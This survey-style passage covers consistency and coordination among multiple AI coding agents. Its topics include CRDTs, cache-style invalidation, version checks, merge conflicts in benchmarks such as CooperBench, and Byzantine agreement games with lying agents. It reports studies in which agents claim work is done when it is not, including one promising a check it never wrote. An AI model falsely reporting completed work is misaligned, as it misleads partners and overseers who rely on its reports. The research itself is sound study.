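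They also attribute the misalignment between agents in Cemri and colleagues' catalogue of failures to stale reads and inconsistent state. But Khan finds concurrency failures largely absent from the catalogue, because current benchmarks seldom make agents compete for shared state. If Khan is right, the catalogue can't show how common these failures are. Lyu and colleagues also found that existing benchmarks lacked such conflicts, so they had to write their own conflicting tasks.

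Yang and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that vary the amount of conflict and measure its effects separately. A team of agents might succeed 70% of the time and fail another 20% because of stale reads, which an overall score would not show. Khan provides some evidence from real software, having used a project's own test for a reported bug to reproduce a lost update in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application. One agent's change disappeared without an error message.

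## Keeping several copies of shared work consistent

Most shared work exists in several copies. Coding agents often have their own copies of a repository, and each agent's context holds copies of the files it has read. The copies no longer match as soon as someone changes one of them. A live cluster is an exception because it has only one current state, even if an agent's knowledge of it is out of date.

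*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example of a stale read. An agent reads in an online shop's configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent, still relying on what it read, tells a user that an order of 60 does not qualify.

Agents can each edit their own copy and merge the edits by a rule that gives every copy the same content. Alternatively, the system can keep one official version and mark older copies as invalid, so that agents have to fetch the new version before using it.

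### Merging that always converges

A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, is a data structure whose copies always end up identical once they have exchanged their edits. Some programs use CRDTs to let several people type in one document at once.

Suppose two agents each have a copy of the list `red, blue`. Agent A inserts `green` after `red`, while agent B inserts `yellow` in the same place. If each tells the other to insert its word at position 2, A's copy becomes `red, yellow, green, blue` and B's becomes `red, green, yellow, blue`. Both agents have applied both edits, but their copies differ.

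A CRDT gives each item a permanent identifier and records each insertion by the item it follows, such as "`green`, after `red`". If two agents insert items after the same neighbour, a fixed rule decides the order, such as putting the lower-numbered agent's item first. Both copies then become `red, green, yellow, blue`, whichever edit arrives first.

Edits must produce the same result whatever order they arrive in, even if some arrive twice. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) meets both requirements with a simple method. Each copy keeps the set of all edits it has received, two copies merge by taking the union of their sets, and a fixed procedure computes the content from the merged set.

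*Strong eventual consistency* guarantees that any two copies that have received the same edits are identical. Agents need no locks, and no edit disappears in the merge. But the guarantee doesn't cover how soon edits arrive or prevent semantic conflicts. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) points out, for example, that two incompatible definitions of a function can both survive the merge.

### Five agents in one document

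Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, used a CRDT to let agents write small web applications together. One agent writes an outline of the program with gaps marked "TODO". Up to five agents then fill the gaps in the shared document without sending each other messages. The software notifies them of every change, so they can skip finished gaps, use types that other agents have defined, match the other agents' naming, and back off if their edits overlap. Finally, an evaluator agent checks the code for compiler errors and repairs or reports them.

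To claim a gap, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds, and checks whether the name is still there. If two agents write their names at about the same time, a fixed rule picks the same winner in every copy. Pugachev argues that two agents therefore can't both get the same gap, but this assumes that all updates arrive before the check. The median update took 50 milliseconds, and the slowest 5% took at least 200. Suppose agents A and B claim the same gap and the rule picks B, but B's name takes 200 milliseconds to reach A's copy. After 50 milliseconds, each agent still sees its own name and starts work. By the time every copy shows B's name, both agents are filling the gap.

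Pugachev ran 600 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of six applications, the agents worked in sequence 50 times and in parallel 50 times.

| Application | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
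| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

Parallel work was 13.1% slower on average. The three applications that took longer were those whose parts depended most on each other, such as a timer whose controls and display share the same data. However, Pugachev judged how dependent the parts were by inspecting the finished code, and the paper describes the Markdown editor as loosely connected in one place and highly connected in another.

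Pugachev attributes most of the slowdown to the extra code, since parallel teams took less time per character on five of the six applications. But several agents writing at once should produce more characters per second, and a user has to wait for the whole program. The extra code also brought little benefit. When Claude graded the programs, parallel teams scored 25% higher on performance, 7.7% lower on code quality, and only 1% higher overall.

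All copies converged in all 600 trials, but semantic conflicts remained, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated a semantic conflict rate of 5–10%. However, the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average to 5–10%. The figures may measure different things, but the paper doesn't explain them, so the true rate could be much higher than the 5–10% estimate.

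### Adding claims and showing disagreements

Cho and Lee tested whether agents need more than a shared document whose copies converge. They gave two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents ten minutes to write a financial ledger of at least fifteen files, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. In one version, the agents could also claim files, send messages and see what the other was doing. The software rejected a claim if the other agent already held the file, but it did not stop an agent from editing a file it had not claimed.

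| Arrangement | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, separate copies merged at the end | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents, shared files only | 0.575 | 11 |
| Two agents, shared files with claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

Separate copies did worst partly because the merge kept only the later version of each file, so one agent's main server file replaced the other's. Git would have flagged that conflict, so this result is weak evidence about more careful merging. It is also uncertain whether claims improve on shared files alone. A version with the same instructions to collaborate but no tools for claims scored 0.588, and its difference from the full system was not statistically significant.

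Some of the gain over a single agent had nothing to do with consistency. Across several models and tasks, lone agents wrote a minimal program and gave up in 31% of runs, compared with 5% for pairs. Larger teams did worse on the ledger. Three agents scored 0.553 and four scored 0.489, less than one agent working alone.

Automatic merging can also hide disagreements, a weakness that Volkov and colleagues address with StateFuse. Suppose one agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March. Many memory systems keep only the latest value. StateFuse keeps both dates and shows that they conflict, so an agent can check before it acts, and a later correction can withdraw the wrong date.

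In a simulated task where agents could verify facts, those that saw conflicting recorded values always succeeded. Agents that saw only one value succeeded 60% of the time and confidently acted on a wrong value the other 40%. A plain list of all the recorded values worked as well as StateFuse. On 282 questions from an existing benchmark, accuracy was 97.5% whether or not the method kept conflicts, because the latest value was usually right.

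### Following a document through MESI

Some conflicting decisions cannot be sensibly merged. *S-Bus* gives the example of two agents that choose different databases, PostgreSQL and DynamoDB, for the same project. Keeping both would not produce a usable design. It is safer to let only one agent at a time make such changes and to ensure that the others stop using the old version.

Computer processors have a similar problem, because each core keeps copies of data from main memory in its own small cache. The MESI protocol, which dates from 1984, keeps those copies consistent. It is named after the four states a copy can have: modified, exclusive, shared and invalid. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies MESI to documents that agents share. A central program stores the official version of each document and tracks the state of every agent's copy.

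Suppose agents A and B have both read version 1 of a project plan, and A wants to change it.

| Event | A's copy | B's copy | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents have read the plan | Shared | Shared | 1 |
| A gets permission to edit | Exclusive | Invalid | 1 |
| A edits its copy | Modified | Invalid | 1 |
| A commits the change | Shared | Invalid | 2 |
| B needs the plan and fetches it | Shared | Shared | 2 |

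"Exclusive" means that A has the only valid copy besides the official one, and "modified" means that A's copy is newer than the official version. If B never needs the plan again, the system never sends it version 2. In the variant that Parakhin recommends by default, B's copy becomes invalid only when A commits, so B can keep using version 1 while A is editing.

### How much resending this avoids

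Parakhin compares this with a system that sends every document to every agent at every step. Sending a document of |*d*| tokens to *n* agents over *S* steps uses *n* × *S* × |*d*| tokens. Five agents that receive an 8,192-token plan at each of fifty steps would use 2,048,000 tokens, even if the plan never changed.

With invalidation, each agent fetches the document once at the start and at most once after each change. If there are *W* changes, the cost is at most *n*(1 + *W*)|*d*|. Parakhin uses a looser limit, *n*(*n* + *W*)|*d*|, and divides it by the cost of resending everything, which gives

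saving ≥ 1 − (*n* + *W*)/*S*

With four agents, forty steps and two changes, the saving is at least 1 − 6/40, or 85%. Parakhin reports savings of 95% when 5% of the agents' actions were changes and 84% when half were.

These figures come from a simulation in which agents acted in 75% of steps and chose among three documents at random. Parakhin calls the lack of tests with real workloads the most significant limitation. The comparison also favours the proposed method, because the baseline sends agents everything at every step, while many real agents already open files only when they need them.

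In a simulation of agents that held only a reference to each document and fetched the text on demand, the variant Parakhin recommends by default used 341,036 tokens, while one that updated the agents' copies after every change used 16,798. Parakhin therefore advises against the default for these systems, but also argues that invalidation suits modern agents partly because they can fetch documents on demand.

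The protocol is also meant to limit how long an agent can use an outdated copy, but the paper does not establish that it does. The limit, *K*, is a number of steps in some parts of the paper and a number of changes in others. With *K* = 0, an agent must check with the central program before each use, which removes the savings. Parakhin reports that an automated check of all possible sequences of events for three agents found no violation with *K* = 3. But the published specification has no rule forcing an agent to refresh its copy in time, and its formula subtracts a version number from a count of steps. By that formula, five reads in a row would break the limit even if the document had not changed.

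An agent's permission to edit is a lease that expires after 30 seconds by default, and the central program then discards any unfinished change. Parakhin found that this could discard valid edits when model responses took more than 20 seconds on a slow cloud service.

### Removing outdated text from the context

Marking a copy as invalid does not remove the old text from an agent's context. Liu and colleagues tested how much this affects three live models. They gave each model forty questions to answer from a set of files, after replacing at least one relevant fact with a false one. As soon as the agent had read the false fact, the software restored the true one. The table gives the number of correct answers out of forty.

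| Treatment of the old text | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent had to view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Old text corrected or removed | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The method in the last row, Concord, records which file, version and lines each piece of text in the agent's context came from. If those lines change slightly, Concord corrects the text. If they change more, it removes the text and tells the agent to read the file again. The alert named the changed file but left the agent to decide whether to reread it, which may be why it helped less.

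The perfect scores came from favourable conditions, in which every change affected something the agent had just read and Concord was monitoring the tool that made the changes. It would miss changes made any other way unless someone extended the monitoring. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the method that showed agents the changes. But editing earlier text makes the model reprocess everything after it, and a token count does not fully reflect that extra computation. CoAgent's notifications avoid this by adding the new value at the end of the context, but they leave the old one in place.

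### Knowing what an agent has read

Invalidation works only if the system tracks which agents have read what. Otherwise the system must either notify every agent of every change, which brings back much of the overhead that invalidation was meant to avoid, or risk leaving some agents with outdated information. Optimistic concurrency control also can reject a change based on outdated information only if it has a record of what that information was.

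Agents do not reliably report which version of a record they have read. Zheng and colleagues had models state the version number, and software compared it with the current number before allowing a write. This let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions. Phi-4-mini, a small model, misstated the version it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. For example, an agent that has read version 17 might report 18. If another program then creates version 18, the check passes even though the agent never read that version. When the software itself tracked which version each agent had read, no unsafe writes got through.

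*S-Bus* builds such a record without extra work by the agents. The agents request each piece of shared state from a server, which logs the piece and its version. When an agent submits a change, the server uses the log to check for conflicts, as in optimistic concurrency control.

In one example, four agents work on a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them read that the project uses PostgreSQL and start writing a database migration and a set of tests. A third agent then switches the project to SQLite, so the first two are now writing for the wrong database. The log lets the server reject both of their submissions, when otherwise no error would appear.

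In a test where four agents designed data pipelines, 590 of 639 accepted changes (92%) relied on outdated information with the check off, compared with none of 638 with it on. In a separate comparison, PostgreSQL and Redis, an in-memory database, were as safe as the log when they applied similar checks, so the log's main advantage is convenience.

In the software tasks, 73.9% of reads were invisible to the server at the step where they occurred, with a range of 51% to 84% across tasks. In most of these reads, an agent used something already in its context. For example, if it requested a database description at step 5 and used it again at step 12, the server received no request at step 12. The measurement relied on finding the names of shared pieces in the agents' output, so it missed paraphrases and counted some mentions that had no influence on the work.

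The problem is smaller if the server keeps its log for the whole session, because the request from step 5 is still in the log at step 12. In a later test, such a log contained 99.8% of the pieces that agents said they had used. But agents overstated what they used. A human reviewer rejected 49% of the claims in a sample, and a language model rejected 32%. *S-Bus* wrongly infers from this that the log covers less than 70% of genuine reads. A log that contains almost everything the agents reported also contains almost all the genuine reads among those reports. The greater risk from overstated reads is that the server rejects work because of changes that did not matter. Reads that agents failed to report could still be missing from the log.

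An accurate log also does not guarantee that the agent has used the new information. In one experiment, software brought the log up to date by requesting the current version whenever an agent mentioned a piece of shared work. But the software did not make the model rewrite its answer, and the final result was just as corrupted as without any check.

The check did not improve the quality of the work either. When each of four agents had its own piece to write, a language model judged all 300 results coherent with the check and all 300 coherent without it. When all four wrote to the same piece, all 90 results contained contradictions with the check, compared with 77 of 90 without it. With the check, the server made agents retry until most of their changes went through, so one agent would set the share of equities in a portfolio to 65% and the next would set it to 60%. Without the check, most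 of the conflicting changes were lost.

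## Settling conflicts between code changes by conversation

Automatic merging can give every agent the same file, and a version check can reject outdated work, but neither determines what the combined code should do. Agents might settle this by exchanging messages, as human programmers do. They would have to handle both textual conflicts, where two agents change the same lines and git stops the merge, and semantic conflicts, which git does not detect.

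Suppose a program has a function `timeout()` that returns 30, meaning 30 seconds. Agent A switches the program to milliseconds, while agent B adds a new function in another file:

```python
# settings.py, changed by agent A
def timeout():
    return 30_000                  # was: return 30

# retry.py, added by agent B
def max_wait(attempts):
    return attempts * timeout()    # expects seconds
```

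B's test checks that `max_wait(2)` returns 60. It passes in B's copy, where `timeout()` still returns 30, and A's tests pass in A's copy. The agents edited different files, so git merges their changes without a conflict. But in the merged code `max_wait(2)` returns 60,000, and B's test fails. Without that test, the program would run but wait a thousand times too long.

Textual conflicts are common in practice, as they were in Anthropic's C compiler project. Coding agents often submit work as a pull request, a set of changes that a project can accept or reject. *AgenticFlict* (2026) collected over 142,000 agent-written pull requests and simulated merging about 107,000 of them, of which 27.67% produced a textual conflict. The study does not compare these with pull requests written by people, so the rate may not be unusual. It also does not count semantic conflicts, which often appear only when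 someone runs the merged code.

### Two agents, two features

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the merged code in *CooperBench*. They started from real pull requests to twelve open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust, and wrote 34 pools of features that a team might plausibly add to the same version of a library, with tests for each feature. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. Each pair of features from the same pool makes a task, for 652 tasks in total.

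The researchers also checked that the features in each pool are compatible by writing a single solution that contains all of them and passes every test. But in 77.3% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the library. It can take up to 100 actions, and any message it sends appears in its partner's context at the next step. Afterwards, software merges the two sets of changes with git's standard method. If that does not produce working code, it keeps both agents' versions of the conflicting lines, and as a last resort it has a small language model repair the conflict. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

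| Model | Tasks completed by one agent | Tasks completed by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

All five models did worse in pairs, although two agents could take twice as many actions as one. Overall, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

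In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent added another feature that had to pass. But the drop was steeper than it would have been if features failed independently, in which case the two-agent result implies about 57% for three agents and 47% for four.

Dividing the work does not have to reduce success this much. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10. Even when each agent was able to implement its own feature alone, pairs running the best models failed about half the time.

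### Fewer merge conflicts, but no more working code

The researchers repeated the tasks without messages. The table gives the percentage of tasks that had passed both sets of tests after each stage of merging.

| Model | Messages | Standard merge | Keeping both versions | Repair by a small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 13.9 | 26.7 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 20.4 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 12.3 | 26.8 | 27.3 |
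| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 16.7 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| Average of all five | No | 8.6 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Average of all five | Yes | 10.7 | 16.0 | 17.1 |

Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, and they helped GPT-5 and Claude when git alone did the merging. The advantage disappeared once the software kept both versions of conflicting lines, so a mechanical rule applied afterwards could evidently do much of what the agents achieved by talking. None of the final differences was statistically significant. Messages made up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions.

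One failed task involved Jinja, a library that generates text from templates. Its `groupby` filter sorts items into groups. Agent 1 had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" belong to the same group, and agent 2 had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the first lines of the same function. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, and almost all the messages were about who would edit which lines. Agent 2 added both options to avoid a conflict, but reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. It should have been off, as agent 1 had stated, and neither agent noticed the discrepancy.

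Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to edit but neglect to agree on what the code should do. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told agents they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should divide files into exact line ranges, but did not ask them to agree on default values or behaviour. The researchers found that better prompts helped only marginally, but they had revised the prompt mainly to prevent overlapping edits.

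### Unanswered questions and broken promises

The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. In 13 of them, the main problem was communication. Agents sent vague messages, repeated the same status report, or raised a point too late for their partner to act on it. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both agents kept working from their own assumptions.

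In 16 runs, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 of a file and later marked this as complete, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner could not find out, because neither agent could see the other's copy.

The remaining 21 runs failed because an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner were not carrying it out. This often leads to duplicate work. In one case, agent A was writing a pattern to recognise identifiers in curly braces and warned agent B that adding the same code would cause a conflict. B added its own version anyway, without the braces. The merged code contained B's version, so the tests for A's feature failed.

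Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes models less likely to accept claims they cannot check, which makes it harder to work with a partner whose changes they cannot see. The broken promises suggest that some distrust is justified. The researchers propose making claims checkable, for example by pasting the new first line of a function into the message. In the Jinja task, that could have exposed the wrong default.

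Some successful pairs made very specific agreements, though this was rare. One agent said it would edit lines 68–84, and its partner replied that it would insert its own function after line 84. Another agent offered two complete ways to divide the work and let its partner choose.

### Shared code, shared notes and enforced rules

The gap between single agents and pairs has narrowed with newer models. In a May 2026 report from the benchmark's developers (CooperBench, 2026), single agents running on GPT-5.5 completed 56% of tasks and pairs completed 51%. These pairs could also exchange code through git, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

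Access to each other's code caused a new problem, with both agents submitting identical changes in 32% of pairs. The report attributes this to agents copying from each other until only one of the two features was left. That can be true of every such pair only if nearly all the successes came from the other pairs. Only 13% of pairs merged cleanly, and when changes conflicted, the software tested only the first agent's version. In many successful pairs, therefore, one agent's version must already have contained both features.

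Teams with a lead agent completed 61% of tasks, more than single agents did. The lead and the other agent each wrote a feature, and the lead then combined them. They shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. In one test, the full team completed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Teams took longer than single agents because the lead typically needed another two minutes after its teammate had finished. When teams failed, the combined code was usually so broken that the tests could not start.

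The benchmark may have understated all these results. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, which raises the success rate of pairs with git to 59.1% and of teams with a lead to 74.4%. However, if these are the same runs as in the May report, each arrangement had succeeded on more than fifty of the excluded tasks, so not all of those tasks were impossible. Pairs also still do worse than single agents with at least one model. On 47 of the remaining tasks, single agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26, while pairs completed 13.

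The Relic system turns agreements between agents into rules that software enforces. After repeated failures, for example, one team adopted a rule that nobody could approve a changed interface without comparing it with the written specification and providing current test results. With Relic, pairs of Claude agents completed 28 of the 47 tasks, more than twice as many as ordinary pairs and about as many as single agents.

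Du and colleagues also tested how much enforcement matters by giving such rules to agents that had not helped write them. Agents without the rules passed 25.4% of tests, agents that could read them passed 34.6%, and agents whose software also enforced them passed 41.2%. Enforcement directly addresses the broken promises in CooperBench, because an agent cannot get its change approved just by saying that the tests passed.

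Current models still report work as done when it is not. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated company where 26 colleagues each knew part of what the software had to do. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, but learned only 64% of the requirements that colleagues knew. Tests failed for 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed.

### A manager, separate worktrees and tests

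Another approach is to leave agents less to negotiate. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system in which a manager agent divides the work among several engineer agents. The manager first builds a graph of the dependencies between parts of the program. If `parser.py` needs `tokens.py`, no engineer starts on the parser until `tokens.py` is in the main version. Files that depend heavily on each other go to the same engineer. The manager's instructions follow a fixed format that lists the files, functions and dependencies involved.

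Each engineer in CAID works in a *git worktree*, a separate working folder with its own branch, or line of development. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), worktrees share one underlying store of the project's history, so they are quick to create and take up little space, but agents cannot see each other's unfinished edits. An engineer must run the relevant tests and fix any failures before submitting its work, which the manager then tries to merge. If there is a textual conflict, that engineer fetches the latest main version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

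Geng and Neubig tested CAID on the benchmarks Commit0-Lite, with four engineers, and PaperBench, with two. In Commit0-Lite, agents fill in the missing code of Python libraries that come with tests. In PaperBench, they write code to reproduce a research paper, and a language model grades the result.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | CAID | Time compared with single agent | Cost compared with single agent |
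|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 1.2× | 2.4× |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 2.3× | 4.3× |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 1.6× | 2.9× |

CAID scored higher in every case but was slower, even though the engineers worked in parallel. The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 percentage points in the paper's summary both come from MiniMax, the weakest single agent on each benchmark. The other models gained between 3.6 and 7.4 points.

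Geng and Neubig argue that extra computation does not explain the gains, because single agents barely improved when the limit on their steps rose from 100 to 200. But Claude working alone averaged only 67 steps on PaperBench and 85 on Commit0-Lite, so the higher limit would often have made no difference. A fairer test would push the single agent to keep working, as the GitSwarm researchers did.

The evidence for worktrees is better. It includes the comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, in which Claude agents sharing a workspace did worse on PaperBench than a single agent. The manager had only told them to stay out of each other's files. On Commit0-Lite, sharing a folder lowered Claude's score from 59.1% to 56.1%, still above a single agent's score. The manager's plan also mattered a great deal. In two runs on the same library, CAID passed 34.3% of the tests when the manager assigned a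 file that much of the library depended on, and 8.7% when it did not. Eight engineers did worse than four on Commit0-Lite.

CAID's tests can still miss semantic conflicts, because engineers run them before the merge. In the `timeout()` example, B's test would pass in B's worktree if B had started before A's change reached the main version. The merge would then succeed, and the error would remain until someone tested the combined code. Having the manager review every round of work before merging raised the pass rate on eight libraries from 55.1% to 60.2%, but the runs took 64% longer.

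Geng and Neubig did not test CAID on CooperBench, where agents never see the tests, so there is no direct comparison between CAID and negotiation by message. A lead agent also does not reliably justify its cost with current models. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built applications alone or as a lead with subagents, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

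## Agreeing on a number when some agents may be faulty

The agents in CooperBench sometimes made false claims to each other, such as saying they had added a check they never wrote. A team may have to make a joint decision even when some members are unreliable. Researchers usually study this problem with a simple task in which all agents must agree on the same number and no number is better than another.

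The classical version is the *Byzantine agreement problem*. Each of *N* participants starts with a value, and up to *B* of them may be Byzantine, but the honest ones don't know which. After exchanging messages, the honest participants must all decide on the same value. If the honest participants all started with the same value, they must choose it, which rules out trivial solutions such as always choosing zero.

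With unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues require more than two-thirds of participants to be loyal, so the number of participants, *N*, must be at least 3*B* + 1, where *B* is the number of liars. It takes four participants to tolerate one liar, seven to tolerate two and thirteen to tolerate four. The condition assumes that liars can tell different participants different things.

### Why three participants cannot cope with one liar

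Suppose participant P has to send a number to Q and R. If P is honest, the other honest participants must adopt P's number. If P is lying, Q and R must still end up with the same number. To check, Q and R tell each other the number they received from P.

Q heard 10 from P, but R reports having heard 20. If P is honest and R is lying, Q must choose 10. If P told them different numbers, Q only has to match R. Q cannot tell which is true, so its only safe choice is 10. But if P is the liar, R has heard 20 from P and 10 from Q, so by the same reasoning it must choose 20, and the two honest participants disagree.

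Adding a fourth participant, S, solves the problem. Q, R and S tell each other what they heard from P, and each takes the middle of the three numbers. If P is honest and R is lying, Q has two reports of 10 and one false report, so the middle number is 10. If P is lying, the other three are honest and all have the same three numbers, so they all pick the same middle number.

The argument extends to larger groups. If six participants could always tolerate two liars, then three participants could each simulate two of the six and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible.

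### Asking language models to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) turns this problem into a game for language models. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents simultaneously propose a number and give a short public reason. They then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is a valid consensus only if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

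The researchers first ran 600 games without any liars, using teams of 4, 8 or 16 agents. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two fairly small open-weight models.

| Games without liars | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there might be liars | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there were none | 75.4% |
| Teams of four, both models | 46.6% |
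| Teams of sixteen, both models | 33.3% |

Most failures were timeouts. A short program would never fail at this task, because it could make every agent switch to the lowest number from the first round, and they would all agree in the second. The language models had to find such a rule themselves, and their prompt only told them to look at what most agents were proposing. With four agents, the starting numbers are all different in about 89% of games, so at first there is no most common number. The lack of a most common number can't fully explain the failures, because larger teams did worse even though they are more likely to start with a matching pair.

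The warning about liars lowered the larger model's success rate by 16 percentage points and roughly doubled the time it took to agree. But the prompt without the warning stated that all agents were honest and instructed the model to trust them, so the effect of the warning alone may be smaller.

### Why liars caused timeouts and not wrong numbers

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to a team of eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. Even one liar sharply reduced the success rate. In most of the failures, the agents ran out of time, and games rarely ended with an invalid result.

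The stopping rule makes this outcome likely because the threshold is two-thirds of all agents, including the liars. The table shows what happens if all the liars vote to continue, which their prompt describes as usually the best choice.

| Liars | Agents in total | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who can vote against stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
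| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four liars, one hesitant honest agent was enough to keep the game going, but to spread a false number the liars would have had to persuade all eight honest agents. They also had little reason to try, since the rules counted a timeout as a win for them.

This does not explain why one liar did so much damage, since the vote could still pass with two honest agents against it. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it gave honest agents two conflicting rules for winning. Under one, *all* agents had to propose the same number, while under the other only the honest ones did. An agent that followed the first rule would wait forever for the liar to agree. Even with clearer instructions, an agent that sees one number that differs from the rest can't be sure whether it comes from a liar or from an honest agent that has not yet changed its mind.

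Eight honest agents and four liars make twelve participants, one fewer than the 3*B* + 1 condition requires, while the games with fewer liars satisfy it. But the failures are not evidence for or against the theorem, because the liars had to send the same message to everyone. P could not have told Q and R different numbers in this game. All agents see the same list of proposals, so they could agree by applying any fixed rule to it, such as taking the middle number, no matter how many liars there were.

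In another respect, the game is harder than the classical problem. The final number must be one that an honest agent started with, whereas the classical problem restricts the choice only if all honest participants start with the same value. If nine agents propose nine different numbers, and one agent is dishonest but otherwise behaves like the others, no method can guarantee that the group avoids the dishonest agent's number.

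### Trimming the extreme values

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave language models part of an algorithm from the 1980s. Each agent discards the *B* lowest and *B* highest numbers it receives before choosing its next number. The original algorithm then computes the next number from the remaining ones by a fixed rule, such as averaging them.

Suppose three honest agents hold 10, 20 and 30, and a faulty agent reports 50. Each honest agent drops the lowest and highest numbers, which leaves 20 and 30, and moves to their average, 25. This removes the honest 10 as well as the false 50, because the agents have no way to identify which extreme is false.

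The method also works if the liar tells different agents different things. If the liar sends 0 to the agent that holds 10, and 50 to the other two, the first agent keeps 10 and 20 and moves to 15. The others move to 25 as before. The gap between the honest agents shrinks from 20 to 10. It at least halves in every round, so after five rounds it is less than 1.

This is called *approximate agreement*. The honest agents' final numbers are within a chosen distance of each other and between their lowest and highest starting numbers, but need not match any original proposal. No agent started with 25, so Berdoz and colleagues would have counted that result as invalid, whereas Anand and Pappas accept any number that all honest agents share. An average may be fine for a budget, but not for a choice between two databases. Rounding does not always produce exact agreement, since 24.4 and 24.6 round to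 different whole numbers. If faulty agents can send different messages to different agents, exact agreement takes at least *B* + 1 rounds in the worst case.

In the experiment, fifteen honest agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. They ran on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model than those in the earlier study. Each round, they saw only the numbers from the previous round, without any reasons. Software did the trimming, but the model chose its next number instead of following a fixed rule. The game lasted a set number of rounds, so liars could not prolong it by voting.

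Without trimming, agreement became less likely as Anand and Pappas added liars. The agents often failed to agree with far fewer liars than the seven that the classical condition allows for fifteen honest agents. With trimming, the agents agreed in nearly 100% of games. The table gives results from a smaller test, with ten games per setting. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are.

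| Temperature | Trimming | No liars | Two liars | Four liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | No | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | No | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Yes | – | 100% | 90% |

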